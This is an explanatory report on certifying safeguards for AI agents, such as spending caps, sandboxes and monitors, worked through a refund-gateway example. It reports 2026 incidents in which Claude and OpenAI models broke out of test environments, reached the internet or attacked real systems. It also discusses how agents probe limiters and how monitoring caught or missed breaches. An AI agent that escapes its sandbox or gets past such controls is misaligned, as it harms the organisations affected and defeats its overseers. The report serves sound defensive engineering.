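In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their own programs before the acceptance tests, and that these programs failed less often than those in the UCLA studies that reported failure rates. They found no sign that the UCLA studies had tested for statistical independence. They also cited a NASA-led experiment that one of the critics had taken part in. It used 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, and again found that failures weren't independent.

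Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument. A more careful process might well reduce shared failures, but the critics needed to measure those failures to show it. The reply also gives figures that favour N-version programming. In the original experiment, a single version failed on about 0.07 per cent of inputs, and an average group of three failed on about 0.004 per cent. Voting therefore made the system about 17 times more reliable, although the individual failure rates imply that it would have been more than 600 times more reliable if the versions had failed independently. Several versions can be worth having even when multiplying their failure rates is not valid.

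Michael Lyu, one of the original critics, still called fault correlation "a debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, which he co-wrote with Cai and Vouk.

The question has become practical again because language models make extra versions of a program cheap to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to generate many programs from one specification. A gateway vendor could generate many versions of its limiter for a few dollars. Programs from one model may share more mistakes than programs from 27 students, so the vendor should measure how many mistakes the versions share before claiming any benefit from using several.

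### A three-layer architecture from 2026

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes certifying AI agents in three layers, each with its own probability of working. Its example is a care-home robot that has to visit three rooms and bring residents water.

- The user layer checks the robot's plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules before the robot moves.
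- The operational layer checks that the current conditions are ones for which somebody has certified the robot. It might block a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way.
- The functional layer controls speed, force and distance while the robot acts.

These layers aren't backups for one another. Each guards against a different danger, so the robot is safe only if all three work. The paper therefore multiplies success rates, not failure rates:

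0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.857.

Each factor after the first is the chance that a layer works given that the earlier ones did, so the formula doesn't assume independence. Adding layers of this kind covers more dangers, but it can't turn three ordinary success rates into one failure in a million. In the example, something goes wrong about one time in seven. Bensalem and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration and call the results a "certification target rather than deployable certificates".

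The proposal avoids the mistake of multiplying failure rates, but it doesn't solve the problem of an agent that chooses its attempts. Bensalem and colleagues set the operational layer's overall success rate at 90 per cent for a purpose-built checker under non-adversarial conditions. They cite a benchmark in which language models without such a checker missed 12 per cent of out-of-scope requests, and 71 per cent after adversarial changes to the wording. If the operational layer missed 71 per cent, the product of the success rates would fall from 0.857 to about 0.27. The rates must also be remeasured whenever the model changes, and Bensalem and colleagues concede that standard statistical methods don't fit an agent whose every step depends on earlier ones.

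One of the paper's formulas is wrong as well. It starts with 1, subtracts each layer's failure probability, and adds back the probability that each pair fails together. The result is supposed to be a lower bound on safety. But when all three layers fail at once, the formula subtracts that case three times and adds it back three times, so it counts the case as safe. In the worked example, the supposed lower bound is 0.830, while the paper's exact calculation from the same failure rates gives 0.826, so a certifier who relied on the formula would overstate the robot's safety.

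A more basic objection for the refund agent is that the functional layer's guarantee assumes the operational layer has worked, which in turn assumes the user layer has worked. The $1,000 cap should hold even if the model is hostile and every earlier check has approved its plan. The shop can use the other two layers to catch bad refunds below the cap, but the claim about the cap shouldn't depend on them.

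### Which claims remain

Each of the main views still allows useful claims about the $1,000 cap, as long as those claims don't include a failure rate for attempts nobody has sampled.

| View | Claim it can support | What that claim leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Functional safety | A rate for hardware faults, and for ordinary requests that resemble the tests | An agent that searches for flaws |
| Aviation | Engineers built the monitor with the care that its worst failure demands | How often the monitor will fail |
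| Security evaluation | A named model, with stated time and access, rarely or never got through | A stronger model or a larger effort |
| Formal verification | No sequence of requests breaks the proved rule while the assumptions hold | The chance that an assumption is false |
| Safety cases | The shop can bear the loss if the limiter fails | A reliable probability for that loss |
| Commercial auditing | One product did better than another in the same test, or had fewer past losses | Losses from new models or a flaw that many customers share |

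An experiment could show whether failure rates deserve a larger role. Researchers would plant flaws of varying difficulty in 20 gateways, so that there are failures to count, and run 300 campaigns against each gateway with a current model. They would publish a predicted failure rate for each gateway, with a margin for better attackers, then repeat the campaigns with every major new model for two years. If the later results stayed within the margin, functional safety engineers would have good grounds for claiming failure rates against AI agents. If a gateway stopped all of the first 300 campaigns but failed to stop 60 of the next 300, its earlier rate would not have been a useful forecast.

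The same experiment could test whether the failure rates of separate layers can be multiplied. Suppose each of two layers, tested alone, fails in 30 of 300 campaigns. If their failures are independent, about three campaigns in 300 should get past both layers together, whereas 30 would mean that the second layer added no protection.

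## Whether a certificate survives configuration, updates and new models

A shop usually changes its refund agent after the certifier has examined it. Suppose a laboratory certifies the gateway in January with the refund cap at $1,000. In March a manager raises the cap to $10,000 for a sale and forgets to lower it. In May the vendor ships a new version that reads amounts in dollars instead of cents, so the stored cap of 1,000,000 now means $1,000,000. In July the shop switches to a stronger model without changing the gateway.

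After the March change, the certified code still works but enforces the wrong number. After the May update, the shop is running code that nobody has evaluated. The July switch changes nothing that the laboratory examined, but the program testing the gateway's limits has become more capable.

Security evaluators and functional safety engineers limit their findings to a fixed version and control every change to it. Commercial auditors and AI developers rely more on repeated testing. A new model affects formal verification specialists least, because their proofs cover every request any model could send.

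### Settings that switch a safeguard off

GitLab, a platform where companies store and build software, runs AI agents that work on its customers' code. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes how a program from Anthropic creates a sandbox that restricts the files and network addresses those agents can use. If the program is missing or can't create the sandbox, the job runs without a sandbox by default. A warning appears in the job's log, and the agent can reach any address its machine can reach. GitLab chose this default so that work would continue.

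GitLab now offers a setting that makes a job fail rather than run without the sandbox, and individual projects can't turn it off. But a project that supplies its own machine image also controls which program the setting checks for, so GitLab warns that the setting can't guarantee isolation for such projects. A laboratory could accurately certify the sandbox program to the highest level, but the certificate wouldn't guarantee that the sandbox starts for every job.

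Another option opens the sandbox to more than 100 outside domains, including public code hosts and cloud storage. GitLab warns that data could leave through them. The refund agent may contact only the payments service, and turning on such an option would end that limit without changing any code.

GitLab's strict mode points to a solution. Administrators set the list of permitted domains, and projects can block more domains but can't add any. A refund gateway could work the same way. Let *C* be a ceiling that only two named people can change, and *c* the cap that shop staff choose. If the gateway rejects any *c* above *C*, then the amount paid in a day, *P*, satisfies

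P ≤ c ≤ C.

A certifier can then make a claim about *C* that holds for every cap the staff might choose. The file that stores *C* needs its own protection. GitLab recommends that named owners approve every change to its agents' configuration file.

AI developers attributed several incidents in 2026 to misconfigured test environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three organisations' systems from test machines that Anthropic wrongly believed had no internet access. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a similar mistake at Irregular, the testing partner in both cases, in which a model attacked a real website. In September, a gap in OpenAI's filter for network names let an agent in training reach the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training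 of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

Anthropic's earliest incident dates to April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the misconfiguration until July. When Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs, it found the problem behaviour in six. An auditor who read 1,000 of those runs, chosen at random, would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing one of the six. Trying to open an outside connection from each test environment would have been a much better check, and Anthropic says that validating the internet paths beforehand could have helped.

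OpenAI noticed its September incident much sooner. Its monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't. Business Standard reports that staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

In its safety case for the run, OpenAI assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring worked, but detection alone didn't end the run.

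### How existing schemes handle updates

Developers sometimes move a safeguard's boundary on purpose. GitLab's sandbox used to let agents write only to their working directory and one folder inside the machine's temporary directory. Models kept trying to use the rest of the temporary directory, so GitLab's *Allow /tmp writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* proposed allowing writes to the whole directory and moving the sandbox's settings somewhere the agent can't write. The change is sensible, but an evaluator would need to check whether any other program on the machine trusts files in that directory.

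Updates can also make a safeguard inconvenient. On June 3, 2026, a change to GitLab's default configuration stopped some agents from starting when the sandbox was on, according to GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026). An operator whose agents won't start has a strong reason to switch the sandbox off until the problem is fixed.

Common Criteria handles updates through a procedure called assurance continuity. The vendor writes an impact analysis that lists each change and the evidence it affects. If the certification body agrees that the effect on security is minor, it extends the certificate to the new version. If the effect is major, a laboratory evaluates the product again, reusing earlier results where it can. For the refund gateway, translating a menu would be a minor change, and spreading the counter store over two data centres would be a major one. The vendor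 proposes the classification and has a reason to call a change minor, so the certification body needs enough expertise to disagree.

Under FIPS 140-3, the standard for the cryptographic modules that might hold the shop's payments key, the work required also depends on the change. Changes that don't affect security and fixes to publicly known vulnerabilities have shorter routes. A module can have a partial retest if the update affects less than 30 per cent of its security-relevant features. Larger changes need a full validation.

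Government reviewers then examine the laboratory's report, which can take much longer than writing the fix. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, an Intel module that entered the queue in June 2025 waited 250 days for a review and took 341 days to reach the final stage. Sec-certs also lists an AWS module that took 377 days, including 329 days of waiting. The programme aimed for a six-month queue by the end of 2025 and no queue by mid-2026, according to a presentation by Jason Lawlor (2025) of the testing company Lightship Security.

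The programme seems to have come close. On November 24, 2026, NIST listed 182 modules in process and named 174 of them. Only 12 were waiting for a review to start. Eight of those had joined the queue since October 28. The other four, all from the manufacturer SK hynix, had waited since 2025. A laboratory has to pay a fee before a review can start, so a shortage of reviewers may not explain their wait.

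The review still takes months. The software company SafeLogic submitted a module on May 19 and expected validation before the end of the year (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). NIST's list shows the module still in comment resolution 189 days after submission. The list doesn't distinguish updates from new modules, so a vendor can't tell from it how long the review of a small patch would take.

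Aviation engineers use a change-impact analysis to trace what a change could affect. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance covers areas such as data flow, control flow, timing, memory use and the separation between components. Suppose the gateway's vendor starts writing each decision to a slower disk before releasing the counter. The change is ten lines long and doesn't touch the limiter's arithmetic. But a timing analysis shows that the gateway now holds the counter for two seconds, while its lock expires after one. Two copies of the gateway can then read the same total and both approve a refund. A test of the log would miss this fault, so engineers have to trace the change's effects to the reservation step and retest it.

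The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices agree some changes in advance, a power Congress gave it in 2022. In its guidance for software that uses AI, the FDA asks for a plan with three parts:

- a description of the intended changes
- the methods and acceptance criteria for testing each change
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release changes that follow it without a new submission.

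The refund gateway's vendor and certifier could use a similar plan for the library that decodes requests. The plan might let the vendor replace the library without a full review if the new version rejects the same 50,000 bad requests, gives the same results as the old one on a month of recorded traffic, and can be rolled back within five minutes. Any change to the reservation step would still need a full review. Such a plan suits a gateway because a gateway's decisions are easy to compare. But the plan has to cover urgent fixes as a class, since nobody can list unknown flaws in advance.

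If a vendor changes formally verified code, engineers can rerun the proof, and the proof assistant will reject any step that no longer holds. Repairing the proof may take weeks, but nobody has to guess whether the change was minor. Rerunning the proof doesn't check updates outside the verified code, such as a new route to the payments service.

### Patching fast or keeping the certified version

Suppose someone publishes a flaw in the refund gateway on Monday and the vendor releases a fix on Tuesday. The shop can either keep running code with a known flaw until the fix is recertified, or install the fix and run code that no laboratory has examined.

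A rough calculation favours the fix. Suppose the published flaw has a 1 per cent chance each day of letting the agent past the cap, and the hurried fix has a 2 per cent chance of introducing an equally serious flaw. If recertification takes 189 days, as long as SafeLogic's module had already spent in the process, the chance of a breach while the shop waits is

1 − 0.99¹⁸⁹ ≈ 0.85.

Waiting for recertification is safer only if it takes two days or less. For a 189-day wait to be safer, the daily chance of exploitation would have to be below about one in 9,400. The 1 and 2 per cent figures are guesses, but a low daily chance is hard to rely on when agents are persistent and flaws are public.

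A certificate that lapses as soon as the shop patches a flaw discourages patching, which is the safer choice. If a customer's contract requires the certified version, the shop may break the contract by fixing the flaw. One remedy would be to extend the certificate provisionally to a security fix for 90 days while the laboratory checks it, provided that the vendor names the flaw, publishes the changes and passes an agreed set of tests. Without those conditions, a vendor could label every release a security fix.

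The FIPS programme has already issued shorter-lived certificates on weaker evidence. In 2024 it eased its backlog by issuing interim certificates after a less rigorous review. These lasted two years instead of the usual five, according to atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*. It would be reasonable to issue interim certificates for urgent fixes too, if they lasted months instead of years.

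Keeping the certified core small also reduces the conflict, because most updates then don't change the core. The conflict remains for flaws like those Guan found in agentgateway, which were in code that reads and routes requests. Any certificate for the refund cap would have to cover that code.

### Whether certificates should expire when models improve

The change to a stronger model in July is the hardest for existing schemes to catch, because they mostly look for changes to the product. In aviation, engineers can replace the complex controller without recertifying the monitor, and this is considered a strength of the approach. Keeping the certificate is justified for a property that holds whatever the controller does, such as the proved arithmetic of the cap, but not for a claim based on attackers having tried and failed.

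Common Criteria and FIPS certificates often last five years. In the earlier Common Criteria example, an expert needed six months to find a flaw in the gateway. If AI progress halves the search time every year, the same search takes less than six days after five years, and the gateway no longer resists even a basic attacker. If the search time halves every four months, the search takes about eight minutes after five years.

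Common Criteria has a procedure called reassessment, in which a laboratory repeats the vulnerability analysis on an unchanged product using current attack methods. Evaluators could treat a much stronger AI model as a reason to start a reassessment.

OpenAI has applied a rule much like expiry to itself. In August 2026, its preliminary assessment was that it couldn't rule out its unreleased model Astra reaching the "critical" level of cyber capability. It then paused Astra work that didn't meet its stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The old controls therefore stopped being good enough before OpenAI had finally classified the model.

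Following the rule caused significant costs and delays to research, and many workloads were still waiting for upgraded environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI also varies its monitoring with model capability. It monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation for models at least as capable as Astra, and most workloads for models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

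A gateway vendor would find such a rule harder to apply. OpenAI can measure its own models and stop its own work, but the vendor doesn't control the models its customers use. Each AI company also defines its own capability levels, so "critical" at one company may not match the top level at another.

The trigger should be the strongest model that an attacker could plausibly use, not the shop's own model, because an outsider can prepare an attack with a newer one.

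Automatic expiry would also create a rush of retesting. If one model release ended 500 certificates on the same day, laboratories couldn't retest all the safeguards, and buyers would either stop using them or ignore the expiry. A better rule would give the vendor a deadline, such as 60 days from the release, to repeat the attack tests with the new model. During that time, shops with a lot to lose would keep less money in their refund accounts.

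The earlier estimate for 300 attack campaigns was $60,000. If six new models are strong enough to require a retest, the vendor pays $360,000 a year, or $360 for each of 1,000 customers. That is a lot for a small shop but very little for a water company.

Only the results of the attack tests should lapse if the vendor misses the deadline. A proof doesn't become less valid when models improve, and neither does an estimate of how often memory chips fail. Letting the whole certificate expire would discard this evidence along with the outdated test results.

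Ideally, testers would get the new model before attackers do. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines recommend using checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training, to attack sandboxes. Unless developers give outside vendors similar access, the vendors will always start their retests late.

### Continuous testing and periodic certification

The best argument for continuous testing is that configurations can go wrong on any day. If a fault can appear at any time and someone checks at regular intervals of *T*, the average delay before discovery is

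T / 2.

That is six months for an annual audit and about six weeks for quarterly retests like AIUC-1's. An hourly test would reduce it to 30 minutes, but an agent paying out $500 a minute could spend $15,000 in that time. The shop would need to test about once a minute, or slow the agent down.

The test can be a simple script that requests a $1,001 refund to a card the shop owns and tries to open a forbidden connection. The gateway should refuse the refund whatever the day's total. The script has to use the agent's ordinary route, because testing a special route would not show whether the limits work on the ordinary one.

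Evidence from 2026 supports checking often. Anthropic's misconfiguration went unnoticed for about three months, although transcripts of the runs existed all along. OpenAI's monitors flagged the September breach within 15 minutes. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the companies, environments and faults differed, but the difference in detection time is very large.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from July's incident through its new monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. This is weaker evidence, because OpenAI's engineers already knew what had happened when they expanded the system, and nobody has published an independent check of the replay.

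OpenAI's design uses lightweight classifiers to decide which activity needs closer review, and also sends a random 5 per cent of the activity they don't flag to the next reviewer. This sampling is worth copying because it gives a running estimate of what the classifiers miss. A shop could do the same by having a person check a random one in twenty of the refunds that its gateway approved.

Supporters of periodic certification reasonably reply that continuous tests check only what someone thought to include. Repeating the $1,001 request would never reveal the number-format bug or show that two simultaneous requests can both pass. An outside expert might find both problems by reading the code, but needs time and a version that isn't changing. The operator also usually runs the continuous tests itself and can drop one that keeps failing.

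OpenAI's experience also supports this reply. In August it described continuous security testing as one of its measures, but the gap in its network filter was still there on September 20. An outside audit might have missed the gap too, and no published study compares continuous testing with outside audits on the same safeguards.

For the refund gateway, the evidence supports a thorough outside evaluation of the reservation code whenever it changes materially, with frequent automated tests of the settings and network routes between evaluations. A failed test should also trigger an automatic response. If the gateway approves the $1,001 refund, it should stop all payments without waiting for someone to read the alert.

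## What a certificate for a relied-on safeguard should state

A certificate should state exactly what the evaluators examined and under which conditions, because otherwise a buyer can't tell whether it still holds. In November 2026 the British company FIOR announced an outside assessment of its AI Gateway, which checks an agent's identity and permissions before letting an action run. According to Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*, the testing company NCC Group judged 72 claims about the product and found none unmet. Its one doubt was whether people with disabilities could install and maintain the gateway securely.

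The assessment followed a scheme run by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). NCC Group (2025) describes the method as based on claims, arguments and evidence. Assessors mark each claim as met, unmet, in doubt or resting on an assumption. Certificates for safeguards could copy this format, because a single pass would hide doubts about individual claims.

The scheme does not issue certifications. It tests whether a product can protect itself, not whether every advertised function works. FIOR's policy engine can limit how often an agent acts, but a shop that read the assessment wouldn't know whether the engine would enforce a limit of ten refunds an hour. According to NCSC's *Cyber Resilience Testing Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025), four of the scheme's five groups of principles match those in a general code of practice for software. Those four would apply equally to other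 kinds of software, such as word processors.

FIOR says no information leaves the customer's premises, but NCC Group's report describes connections from the gateway to a control service that FIOR hosts, and doesn't specify what data they carry. A shop relying on the gateway would need to know what that data is and whether the service can change the rules.

### Limits that a component can enforce

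Some rules don't belong on a certificate at all, because no gateway can enforce them. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, offers a way to sort them. Each rule is rewritten as a list of seven parts:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩.

Here *a* is whoever acts, *x* the type of action, *r* the resource it affects, φ the condition, δ the decision, ε the record of the decision, and *o* the person accountable for the rule. Under the daily cap, the refund agent (*a*) issues a refund (*x*) from the shop's payments account (*r*). The condition (φ) is that the day's reserved total plus the new refund is at most $1,000. The gateway allows or denies the refund (δ) and signs a record of its decision (ε), and the shop's finance manager (*o*) is accountable for the rule.

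Koch then asks whether a component can enforce the rule while the agent is running. The best candidates are rules whose relevant facts a machine can observe before the action, whose wording leaves little to judgement, and whose violations are hard to undo. Applied to the refund agent, the method gives roughly these results:

| Rule | Can the gateway enforce it? | What a certificate can cover |
|---|---|---|
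| Pay out at most $1,000 a day | Yes | The whole rule |
| Refund only the card used for the order, up to the price paid | Yes, if the order database is right | The comparison, but not the database's accuracy |
| Get a person's approval for any refund above $500 | Partly | That a named person approved before payment, but not that the person judged well |
| Refund only genuine complaints | No | Nothing; staff review a sample |
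| Treat similar customers alike | No | Nothing; an auditor compares outcomes afterwards |

The approval rule is easy to overrate. Koch gives the example of a purchasing agent that needs human approval for purchases above €5,000, and rates this rule as highly enforceable. But unless the rule counts related purchases together, the agent could split a large order into smaller ones, as with Brooker's limit on single refunds. The gateway can also confirm that somebody clicked "approve", but not that they read the request. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that people who face frequent approval requests may start accepting them without looking.

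For the same purchasing agent, Koch gives a low rating to the rule that supplier rankings should be "fair, explainable, and contestable", and assigns the rule to design, audits and human review. This seems right, because a component could enforce only some numerical stand-in for fairness, and certifying that would suggest that somebody had shown the rankings to be fair.

The ratings in Koch's position paper are one researcher's judgement, and nobody has tested whether different engineers would sort the same rules the same way. "Block suspicious refunds" leaves much more room for disagreement than the $1,000 cap does. A shop could have two engineers rate its rules separately and leave off the certificate any rule they rate differently.

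### A certificate for the refund gateway

A certificate for the gateway and its rate limiter could look like this. The version number and settings are invented.

| Item | Entry | Why a buyer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | At most $1,000.00 in refunds and store credit per calendar day, New York time; at most ten refunds in any 60 minutes; no outside connection except to the payments service | Testers need a number to try to exceed |
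| Version and configuration | Gateway 4.2, identified by a digital fingerprint of its code; any daily cap up to a $1,000 ceiling | The shop can check that it runs what the laboratory examined |
| Dependencies | Counter store, clock, credential broker, payments service, host machine, update channel | A fault in any of them can break a limit |
| Other paths | One payments key, held only by the broker and accepted only from the gateway's address | A second key would let the agent bypass the gateway |
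| Failure and overload | Refuses a refund if a dependency doesn't answer within two seconds; tested at 1,000 requests a second | A persistent agent can cause an overload |
| Attacker | A hostile model that has the source code and can send any request; a named model failed in 300 campaigns | The result says little about stronger attackers |
| Rule changes | Two named people together can raise the ceiling; the agent can't change any setting | Whoever can edit the cap can defeat it |
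| Logs | The agent can't edit or delete records; the gateway stops paying if it can't write them | People can check later whether the limits held |
| Time to stop | Payments stop within five seconds of a failed test or a staff command | This determines the loss if the limiter breaks |
| Assumptions of use | The clock is right to within a minute; the counter store checks and adds in one step; a firewall restricts the harness | The claims fail if the shop doesn't meet these conditions |
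| Evidence | Proof of the cap's arithmetic; laboratory report on the code that reads and sends requests; the shop's own attempt to pay out $1,001 | A buyer can judge the support for each claim |
| End of validity | A change to the core code, a false assumption, a known bypass or a missed retest | Old evidence may no longer apply |

Engineers have to work out the limits and the dependencies together because an error in a dependency, such as the clock, can weaken a limit. If the clock runs one minute fast, the limiter starts a new day at 23:59. An agent that has already reached its $1,000 daily cap can then pay out another $1,000 before the real midnight.

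To prevent this, let *e* be the largest error that the certificate allows. The gateway sends no payments for a period *e* on either side of midnight by its own clock. With *e* at one minute, it pauses from 23:59 to 00:01. The hourly limit needs an adjustment too, because the clock could be slow at one refund and fast at a later one. To cover 60 real minutes, the limiter has to count refunds over

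60 + 2e minutes,

which is 62 minutes here. If the certificate said only that the clock must be "accurate", nobody could work out either setting.

Refusing refunds when something fails can also make customers wait for money they are owed. Suppose the counter store reserves $62 for the kettle, but its reply gets lost. The gateway refuses the refund, but the $62 stays reserved. Ten such faults would tie up $620 of the day's allowance, though the cap would still hold. The certificate should therefore state who may release a reservation and on what evidence.

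An agent can also attack the log by flooding it with requests. At 1,000 requests a second and one kilobyte per record, the log grows by 86.4 gigabytes a day and fills a 500-gigabyte disk in less than six days. If the gateway kept issuing refunds after the disk filled, nobody could check those refunds against the log. It is safer for the gateway to stop, but then the agent can shut down refunds for every customer. Blocking the agent after the gateway refuses a few of its requests keeps it from filling the disk.

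A certificate that states a time to stop should also define "stop". The NCSC advises that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent. Turner writes in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that in practice this may mean cutting the agent's network access and its connection to the model as well as halting the program. For the refund agent, the stop command also has to freeze the refund queue, which may hold refunds that the gateway has already approved.

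If an automatic test tries the cap every minute and payments stop five seconds after a failed test, a broken limiter can let excess payments through for at most 65 seconds, or about $542 at $500 a minute. The loss is much larger if someone has to notice the fault first. Professional Security quotes Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx as saying that an organisation that can't name who would stop its agent at 2 a.m. has an experiment running in production. The certificate should therefore name the role on duty or require the stop to be automatic.

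The certificate needs two parts because no single organisation can fill in all of it. A laboratory signs the product part, since it can examine the gateway once for all the vendor's customers. Each shop needs its own installation part, covering its keys, clock and staff permissions, which only the shop can check. If the shop signs the installation part itself, that part is a declaration rather than a certification.

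### What official and technical guidance asks for

Six national cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand wrote joint guidance on AI agents called *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* (CISA, 2026). The text, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, describes an attack on a company that gives a scheduling component broad access to its customer-support agent's tools. An attacker takes over the component, and the agent keeps acting on permissions that the company checked only at start-up. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Among other measures, the agencies recommend checking every request at a central policy decision point, which is what the refund gateway is for.

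The agencies also say that analyzing components separately is insufficient, because many security problems arise from interactions between them. They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method of finding hazards in how the parts of a system control one another. The problems caused by interactions are a good reason to require the installation part of the certificate. The product part is still useful, because an analyst who studies the interactions has to know how the gateway behaves.

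The NCSC published interim advice on August 20 that formal guidance will eventually replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice includes two four-level scales. The network scale runs from unrestricted access to no outside access, with the model running locally. The computing scale runs from an agent that shares a machine with other work, without isolation, to an agent on dedicated hardware. The refund agent can't meet the strictest network level because it has to contact the payments service.

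Nvidia's red team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, wrote mainly about coding agents. It requires three controls:

- The agent may connect only to approved network addresses.
- It may not write files outside its workspace.
- It may not write to agent configuration files anywhere, even if a user approves.

NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce limits like these. An application can inspect a tool request before the tool runs, but if the tool starts another program, the application can't see what that program does.

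The table compares the certificate's items with what each of these documents asks for.

| Certificate item | Six agencies | NCSC interim advice, as reported | Nvidia's required controls | Missing from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Rate limits and explicit prohibitions | "Red lines" the agent must not cross | Approved addresses and file locations | An amount and the period it covers |
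| Version and configuration | Approved tool versions; proof that agents run unmodified code | Regular checks of the configuration | Protected configuration files | The exact configuration that the evidence covers |
| Dependencies | Lists of software components | Services the agent can reach indirectly | Helper programs that run outside the sandbox | The clock and the counter store |
| Other paths | Controls wherever information enters or leaves | Connections denied by default | Connections denied unless approved | Proof that the list of paths is complete |
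| Failure and overload | Agents stop and ask a person when unsure | None | None | What the safeguard does when overloaded |
| Attacker | Threat modelling; tests of whether agents can evade controls | Threat modelling; agents may find flaws in the controls | Hidden instructions in material the agent reads | The attacker's skill, time and access |
| Rule changes | Agents can't change their own privileges | Named people answer for the agent | Agents can't edit their settings | Who may raise a numerical limit |
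| Logs | Agents can't write to them; a person reviews requests to delete them | Unalterable where possible | None | What happens when logging fails |
| Time to stop | People can interrupt a task | Immediate halt | None | A maximum in seconds |
| Assumptions of use | General security prerequisites | None | None | Conditions attached to one safeguard's claims |
| Evidence | Attack exercises and outside reviews | Regular checks of the configuration | None | How much evidence is enough |
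| End of validity | Less autonomy after failures | Regular review of the agent's autonomy | None | Events that make old evidence void |

Some of these gaps are reasonable, because the documents tell organisations which controls to put in place, while a certificate has to support a claim about one particular control. But some gaps would be easy to close. For example, if the guidance required every rate limit to state a period, shops would have to decide what "ten refunds an hour" means before buying a limiter.

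NIST doesn't yet have an equivalent document for agents. It is writing "control overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists overlays for single agents and for groups of agents, but both were still proposals in early December. The only draft outline covers predictive AI. NIST changed the project's name from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems in October, after a presidential order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

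NIST's (2026) predictive AI outline contains something close to an assumption of use, because it assumes that an organisation has already put in place the catalogue's baseline controls for moderate-impact systems. An overlay for agents could go further and require a period for every rate limit and a maximum time for every stop command.

### Matching the list to the consequences

Most agents don't need all twelve items. The six agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by their impact, likelihood and reversibility, and the NCSC suggests starting with how much autonomy the agent needs. For a few simple cases, the demands might look like this:

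| Agent | Worst likely result if the safeguard fails | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts replies that staff check and send | A bad draft | No certificate |
| Issues refunds from an account that holds $3,000 | $2,000 lost beyond the cap | Limit, version, dependencies, other paths, failure behaviour and rule changes, with the shop's own tests |
| Issues refunds from an account that holds $50,000 | $49,000 lost beyond the cap | All twelve items, with an outside evaluation of the core code |
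| Sets valves in a water plant | Illness or injury | All twelve items, outside checks of the product and the installation, and a second independent safeguard |

The six agencies would probably not allow the water-plant agent at all, since they say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also give network egress (outgoing connections) as an example of an action that may need a person's approval. Every refund involves an outgoing connection, so staff who followed this advice strictly would have to approve each one. Fixing the single permitted address in advance controls the same risk with much less work.

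Small vendors may object that they can't afford an outside evaluation, which could leave the market to a few large companies. Suppose an evaluation costs $300,000, stays useful for three years, and leads the vendor to improve its limiter from one dangerous failure in 10 years to one in 100. A shop with $50,000 in its refund account then saves an average of $4,410 a year, so 23 such customers together save enough to cover the evaluation's cost of $100,000 a year. If each shop keeps only $3,000 in the account, it saves $180 a year and the vendor needs 556 customers. Nobody has measured whether evaluations improve limiters that much, so the break-even points could be far higher.

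FIOR's experience suggests that a young company can get through an outside assessment. The company was founded in 2025, and its chief executive told Biometric Update that the process took less than six months. This is only weak evidence of how hard it would be to certify a refund cap, because the assessors weren't required to show that every security function worked.

The objection is strongest against outside evaluation and much weaker against the rest of the list. A vendor with five customers can publish the period of its rate limit, what the gateway does when the counter store fails, and how many seconds a stop command takes, since its engineers need to know these things to build the gateway anyway. The vendor can state them in its own declaration and pay for an outside evaluation once it has enough customers to share the cost.
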